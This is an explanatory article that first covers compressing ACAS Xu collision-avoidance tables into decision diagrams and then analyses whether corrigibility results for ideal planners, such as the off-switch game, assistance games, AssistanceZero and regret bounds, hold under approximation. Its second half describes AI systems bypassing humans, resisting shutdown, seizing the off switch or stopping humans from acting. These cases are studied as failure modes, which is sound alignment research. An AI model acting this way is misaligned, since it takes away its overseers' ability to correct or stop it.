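In April 2026, Boniol and colleagues showed that the table's decisions could be compressed without approximation. They used binary decision diagrams, which reach an answer through a series of yes-or-no tests. Each of the table's nearly 90 million states is encoded as a string of 30 bits, which the diagram tests one at a time. If two branches lead to identical decisions from some point on, the diagram stores that part only once.

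The compression works well because neighbouring states usually have the same advice. Boniol and colleagues numbered the grid so that adjacent values differ in only one bit, which lets neighbouring states share more of the diagram. They also used software to search for a better order in which to test the bits. For one table, this cut the diagram from 902,180 nodes to 483,638.

The five diagrams need between 1.8 and 2.8 MB each, or about 12 MB in total, compared with 4.7 GB for the tables. This comparison somewhat overstates the savings, because the tables also store a score for every option. Boniol and colleagues suggest about 94 MB per table as a fairer figure.

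On a desktop computer, a decision took 0.45 microseconds on average with a diagram, 1.6 with a network and 123 with the table. On four small embedded boards, the diagrams averaged 3 to 7 microseconds and the networks 72 to 514. The longest time for any network was about 16 milliseconds. ACAS X can issue new advice every second, so if ACAS Xu works at a similar rate, all these methods are fast enough and saving memory matters more than saving time.

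Boniol and colleagues checked the generated code against every entry in the corresponding table and found the same advice each time. Between grid points, the system uses the advice for the nearest point, so the diagrams preserve the table's decisions there too. The diagrams store only the best option, not the scores, so they wouldn't preserve these decisions in a system that interpolates between scores, as the airliner version does.

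The missing costs also matter when the system is unsure of the state. Suppose three states are equally likely. Turning left costs 1 in two of them and 100 in the third, and turning right costs 2 in all three. On average, left costs 34 and right costs 2, so the system should turn right. A diagram shows only that left is best in two states and right in one, not that turning left in the third state costs 100.

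For the same reason, the diagrams can handle only one intruder. When there are several, ACAS Xu has to combine the costs for each. Boniol and colleagues estimate that storing these costs would take about 15 more bits and make the diagrams much larger.

### Faults that were already in the table

Because the diagrams copy the table exactly, they can also be used to check the table itself. Boniol and colleagues tested the Reluplex properties on the diagrams, and each test either proves a property for every grid state or produces a counterexample. The tables they tested satisfy the property about repeating weak-left advice, so the network's violation of that property did not come from those tables.

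The table itself violates two other properties. After advising a weak left or weak right turn, it sometimes advises a strong turn even when the vertical separation is large. After advising a right turn, it doesn't always advise a strong right turn when a nearby intruder approaches from the left. A network that reproduced the table perfectly would therefore violate both properties.

These two cases don't establish Boniol and colleagues' conclusion that several properties proved for the networks are false for the table. Reluplex tested both properties only with "clear of conflict" as the previous advice, where the table satisfies them, and it proved only the one about the intruder from the left. The first two properties in the Reluplex results concern costs, which the diagrams don't store. Boniol and colleagues also ask whether the table or the stated property should count as correct when they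 conflict.

Better compression wouldn't fix the dangerous advice to maintain a descent or not to climb, since both examples come from the original airliner table. It also wouldn't help when a pilot responds differently from the model. Jeannin and colleagues proposed three ways to improve ACAS X using their safe regions. Designers could penalise unsafe advice when they compute the table, adjust its scores in flight, or check the final advice and replace it if a provably safe alternative exists. The last option is a form of shield, and it would work equally well with a table, a network or a decision diagram. Its guarantee would still depend on the assumptions behind the safe regions, including exact knowledge of where both aircraft are.

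## Do AI alignment arguments based on ideal planners survive approximation?

Decision models also appear in arguments about whether future AI systems would accept human control. Several well-known results in AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems do what people want, concern ideal planners, which make no errors. Under certain assumptions, such a planner would let a person switch it off. Real systems only approximate these planners, so the results apply to them only if the proofs can tolerate errors as large as the ones they make.

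### The off-switch game

In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) ask when a robot would leave its off switch working. The robot is considering an action worth $U$ to a human, but it doesn't know $U$. It can act at once, which earns $U$, switch itself off, which earns 0, or propose the action and wait. If it waits, the human, who knows $U$, either lets it go ahead or switches it off. The robot's only goal is to do what is best for the human.

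A rational human stops the action only when $U$ is negative, so waiting earns $U$ or 0, whichever is higher. The robot's incentive to wait is

$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}[\max(U,0)] - \max(\mathbb{E}[U],0).$$

This is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot's belief allows for both good and bad values of $U$, because the human's decision gives the robot information about $U$. If the switch went off at random instead, as in a power cut, waiting could never beat the better of the other two options.

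How much planning error this incentive can absorb depends on its size. The following numbers are an illustration, not a published result. Suppose $U$ is +10 with probability 0.9 and −10 otherwise. Acting at once is worth 8 on average. Waiting is worth 9, because the human blocks the bad case, so the incentive is 1. By the margin rule for approximate planners, deference is assured only if each value estimate errs by less than 0.5. The more confident the robot is that the action is good, the less error it can afford:

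| Probability that the action is good | Value of acting | Value of waiting | Incentive to wait | Each estimate must err by less than |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 8 | 9 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0.99 | 9.8 | 9.9 | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| 0.999 | 9.98 | 9.99 | 0.01 | 0.005 |

If the robot estimates these values from 100 random samples of $U$ when the probability is 0.99, there is a 37% chance that every sample is good. Acting and waiting then both appear to be worth 10, so even a tiny penalty for asking makes the robot act without asking. A guarantee that the planner is within 0.1 of the best value doesn't prevent this, because never asking loses exactly 0.1 on average, even though it harms the human in 1% of cases.

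The incentive can shrink much faster than the robot's uncertainty. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues plot the incentive for normally distributed beliefs. With a mean of 8 and a standard deviation of 6, as in the first row of the table, it is about 0.25. Halving the standard deviation cuts it to about 0.0035.

In the limit, this becomes an objection that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute calls "fully updated deference". Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) discusses it. A robot that has learned all it can about human preferences gains nothing by asking. That may be harmless if it has learned the right preferences, but a robot with a wrong model of how people behave can become confident in the wrong answer. If it puts the probability at 0.999 when the evidence supports only 0.9, it calculates an incentive of 0.01 instead of 1.

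Programming the robot to be very uncertain isn't a good solution. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the robot produced the most value when its uncertainty matched the evidence. Extra uncertainty strengthened its incentive to wait but made it less useful, especially when it had many actions to choose from.

### When even an exact planner won't wait

Human error also weakens the robot's incentive to wait. Suppose the human makes the wrong decision with probability $e$, whether the action is good or bad. If the action is good with probability $p \geq 0.5$, the incentive in the illustration becomes $10(1-p-e)$. The robot gains by waiting only if the human's error rate is lower than the robot's own chance of being wrong. At $p$ = 0.9, a 5% error rate halves the incentive and a 10% rate removes it. At $p$ = 0.99, even an exact planner would bypass a human who errs 5% of the time.

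Sometimes a robot is right not to let a human switch it off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that is taking a toddler to preschool and shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that when the human is only partly rational, a robot leaves its off switch alone only if it is uncertain about the human's preferences. That uncertainty may not be enough.

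*CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* examines two other assumptions, that the game lasts one round and that asking carries no penalty. Corrigibility means willingness to accept correction or shutdown. In a game of 100 rounds, the robot may take a shutdown order after its first proposal to mean only that this action is bad. It can do better by staying on and proposing something else, so it pauses instead of shutting down. Adding a "wait" reply solves this, because the human can then reject one action without ordering a shutdown. If asking carries a penalty, the robot acts without asking whenever the penalty exceeds its incentive to ask. These failures may be fairly mild, since the robot tends to pause or act cautiously and is unlikely to carry out an action the human has just rejected.

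According to *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (2025), an AI agent might not value learning, and one that does might still not learn our actual preferences. The off-switch theorem assumes that the robot maximises expected utility and updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule. An approximate planner does neither exactly. For example, if it uses a particle filter that has dropped every bad value of $U$, it calculates no benefit from asking.

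### Assistance games and AssistanceZero

The off-switch game is a simple case of an assistance game, in which a human and a machine act in the same environment and share the same reward, $R(s,a^H,a^R;\theta)$. The human's and machine's actions are $a^H$ and $a^R$, and $\theta$ describes the goal, which only the human knows.

Each player's best behaviour depends on the other's. But if a designer fixes a rule for how the human acts given the goal, the machine's side of the game becomes a POMDP. The goal is part of the hidden state, and the human's actions are observations. For example, when someone starts digging a square trench, the machine should raise the probability of goals with a square foundation.

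The designer can then use POMDP planners, but POMDPs are hard to solve exactly. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) studied a much larger problem than earlier research, which had typically used about ten possible goals or fewer. Its assistant helps a player build a house in a version of the video game Minecraft. Only the player can see the plan of the house, and there are over $10^{400}$ possible plans.

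No computer could store a probability for each possible plan, so AssistanceZero uses a neural network to compress its belief about the human's plan. For each of 1,100 positions, the network predicts which of ten block types belongs there, giving 11,000 probabilities. These probabilities omit correlations between positions, although the network updates them from the full history after every action. The network also predicts the human's next action, suggests actions for the assistant and estimates their long-term value. During training, a tree search combines these predictions to choose the assistant's action.

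Laidlaw and colleagues compared AssistanceZero with the reinforcement-learning algorithm PPO over 1,000 test games with a simulated human:

| Assistant | House completed | Human's building actions | Share of house built by assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| PPO, best version | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |
| AssistanceZero without search after training | 80.2% | 158 | 27.3% |

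They also tested it with 16 people, who needed significantly fewer building actions with its help than alone. Participants rated its helpfulness at 3.1 on a five-point scale, compared with 1.7 for an assistant that imitated human helpers and 4.0 for an expert human.

The experiments measured how helpful the assistant was. They did not test whether it would defer to people, and the game had no off switch or command to stop. The assistant could move, place a block, break a block or do nothing. The closest evidence about deference is that after a participant broke one or two misplaced blocks, the assistant often removed others like them. This shows that it could learn from corrections, but doing so also earned it more reward, whereas accepting a shutdown would have meant giving up the chance to earn more.

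A change meant to help training can undermine an assistance game. In one PPO experiment, Laidlaw and colleagues made the learning signal clearer by rewarding the assistant only for its own actions, and the best PPO version used this change. They warn that it could be dangerous, because the assistant might gain if it stopped the human from acting and did the work itself.

### Rewarding deference directly

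In the off-switch game, the incentive to defer disappears as the machine becomes certain, so some researchers have looked for incentives that don't depend on uncertainty. *The Veto Variable* (2026) cites a proposal by the philosopher Elliott Thornley for agents that have no preference between shorter and longer runs. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) keeps the assistance game but requires preferences about shutdown to be independent of preferences about the task.

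*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) proposes an agent that is rewarded for deference itself. The agent maximises a weighted sum of five utilities. In order of decreasing weight, they cover waiting for approval, keeping the off switch usable, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects and doing the task. Waiting scores +1, while acting without approval or switching itself off scores −1. The weights are far enough apart that no task reward can outweigh a safety violation. Waiting therefore scores higher even when the agent knows exactly what the human wants, and the designer chooses the margin.

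The theorem covers two kinds of error. The model error $\varepsilon_{\text{model}}$ is the largest error in the learned total utility, and the control error $\varepsilon_{\text{ctrl}}$ is how far the planner falls short of the best policy. A failure means acting without approval, switching itself off, lying or causing an avoidable irreversible effect. For a single decision,

$$\Pr(\text{failure}) \le (\varepsilon_{\text{ctrl}} + 4\varepsilon_{\text{model}})\left(\frac{1}{\Delta_1}+\frac{1}{\Delta_2}+\frac{1}{\Delta_3}\right),$$

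where the three margins are the least that the agent gains by waiting, being honest and avoiding irreversible effects. If every margin is 1, the control error 0.01 and the model error 0.001, the bound is 4.2%. Halving both errors halves it.

Over $T$ steps with a discount factor $\gamma$, the bound becomes

$$\Pr(\text{failure}) \le \left(\varepsilon_{\text{ctrl}} + \frac{4\varepsilon_{\text{model}}}{1-\gamma}\right)\left(\sum_{j=1}^{3}\frac{1}{\Delta_j-\varepsilon_0}\right)\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^{-t}.$$

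Here $\varepsilon_0 = 2B_{\max}\gamma/(1-\gamma)$, where $B_{\max}$ bounds the size of the reward in one step. This term accounts for the possibility that a safe choice now leads to lower rewards later. The last sum grows exponentially with the horizon because later failures are discounted more, so the same planning error can allow more of them.

At $\gamma$ = 0.05, the last sum is 1 for one step, 421 for three steps and 168,421 for five. Suppose every margin is 1 and $B_{\max}$ is about 5. Then guaranteeing a failure probability below 1% over five steps would require the first factor, which combines the two errors, to be below about nine billionths.

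A discount factor of 0.05 is far too low for most tasks, but the theorem requires a similarly low value. Every margin has to exceed $\varepsilon_0$. The margin for avoiding irreversible effects is at most $\alpha_4$, the weight on that utility, while $B_{\max}$ is more than four times $\alpha_4$ because three other weights are larger. Together these conditions require $\gamma$ to be below 1/9. Nayebi gives a looser limit of at most 1/3 and suggests "reward clipping" for higher values, but doesn't show how clipping would preserve the margins. At $\gamma$ = 0.99, $\varepsilon_0$ is 198 times $B_{\max}$, and no margin can be more than twice $B_{\max}$.

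The limit on model error must also hold for every possible history. Nayebi's abstract refers instead to mean-squared error, which is easier to measure but doesn't support the proof. A network that is perfect except for an error of 10 on one history in a million has a mean-squared error of 0.0001, but its worst-case error is still 10, which makes the bound useless. An agent that plans well might also seek out the history where the network overestimates its reward.

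The theorem's other guarantees for longer tasks are weak. One concerns a meter of lost human control that runs from 0 to 1. Over ten steps without a failure, the theorem limits the chance of the meter exceeding 0.9 to 96%. Another guarantee is that the human will benefit overall, but it holds only if the expected task utility always equals its maximum possible value and there is no error.

Nayebi also proposes an audit that estimates from sampled runs whether an agent ever fails within a fixed number of steps. The agent passes if its estimated failure rate is below 25%. If the agent or its environment behaves randomly, an agent that fails in 10% of runs would normally pass. Nayebi argues that the remaining work is mostly ordinary machine learning, such as collecting better data and measuring each utility accurately. The single-step result partly supports this, since smaller errors make the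 bound smaller. But over longer horizons, better data would not fix the condition on the discount factor.

### Can a performance guarantee rule out resistance?

Vanessa Kosoy, who applies the mathematics of learning to alignment, wants to prove that an algorithm has low regret, meaning that its score is close to that of the best possible algorithm. Steven Byrnes (2021) describes in *My take on Vanessa Kosoy’s take on AGI safety* how such a proof could imply corrigible behaviour. If seizing control of the off switch leads to a bad score, an algorithm with low enough regret will rarely do it. For example, if every such act lowers the score by at least 50 compared with the best policy, and expected regret is at most 5, the algorithm can do it in at most 10% of runs.

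This is the same logic as limiting failures with a penalty, so the objective must penalize interference heavily and the regret must be small compared with that penalty. Most regret bounds for reinforcement learning also assume that the agent can recover from any mistake or start again, because it learns by trying everything. Kosoy drops this assumption by letting the AI hand control to a human at any step. In one version, the human never makes an irreversible mistake and sometimes takes the best action, and the AI takes only actions it is fairly confident the human could take.

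A later proposal allows for human mistakes. Suppose the human has at most a 1% chance of causing an irreversible failure in the next hour. The AI predicts what the human might do, draws five random samples from that prediction and follows the best one. Its chance of causing an irreversible failure is at most 5% if its predictions are accurate, and the proof can allow for limited prediction errors. The AI takes control only if the expected benefit outweighs this risk.

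Byrnes suspects that the regret bound would not be a shortcut to safety. He expects a highly capable AI to plan its own thinking, by choosing which ideas to pursue, setting subgoals and learning which kinds of thought are productive. He argues that, by default, such a system would find that controlling its off switch helped it reach those subgoals. If so, nobody could prove that it has low regret without first solving the problem of its goals.

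Kosoy replies with a comparison to cryptography, where a security proof covers every attack its assumptions allow, so its author doesn't have to list the attacks. She agrees that capable systems will need to plan their own thinking and says she is trying to include this in her theory. Her framework also accounts for harmful goals, which can appear as harmful hypotheses in the AI's prior.

Her reply shows that an indirect proof is possible in principle, but Byrnes doubts that anyone can produce one for a capable system. In the same 2021 discussion, Kosoy claimed that deep reinforcement learning already satisfies bounds of this kind, but conceded that researchers didn't yet know the right prior or how quickly regret falls. Without those, a designer can't calculate the figure of 5 in the example. The bound may also require the AI to model the user's beliefs accurately, and an AI too limited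 to do that could still do serious damage.

Rohin Shah, who has worked on assistance games, raises a different problem. Training a neural network is a search for a program that performs well on the training examples. One program might track its uncertainty about what people want and ask questions for that reason. Another might just have learned to ask in situations like those in training. Both could earn the same training reward but behave differently elsewhere. The theorems about assistance games would apply only to the first. Shah would be more optimistic about assistance games if advanced AI came from explicit planning or search.

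AssistanceZero partly answers this objection. Its network explicitly predicts the player's goal, and the tree search uses these predictions during training. Researchers can also compare the predictions with the real goal. After training, though, the assistant did just as well when the network chose actions without search. Researchers can't tell from the scores whether the network was still reasoning about the player's goal or had learned habits that usually worked.

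Laidlaw and colleagues suggest training language models in a similar way. The assistant would talk with a simulated user without seeing a full description of the user's task, and another model would score the completed conversation against that description. The assistant would get a higher reward for asking useful questions and a lower one for persuading the user that a failed task had succeeded. Training would then tend to favour programs that deal with uncertainty.

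Kosoy's approach offers another reply to Shah, because a regret bound limits what a system does regardless of how it reasons. But the bound has to cover the situations the system will face. If shutdown commands never appear in training, as in the Minecraft game, good training scores provide little evidence about how the system will respond to the first one.
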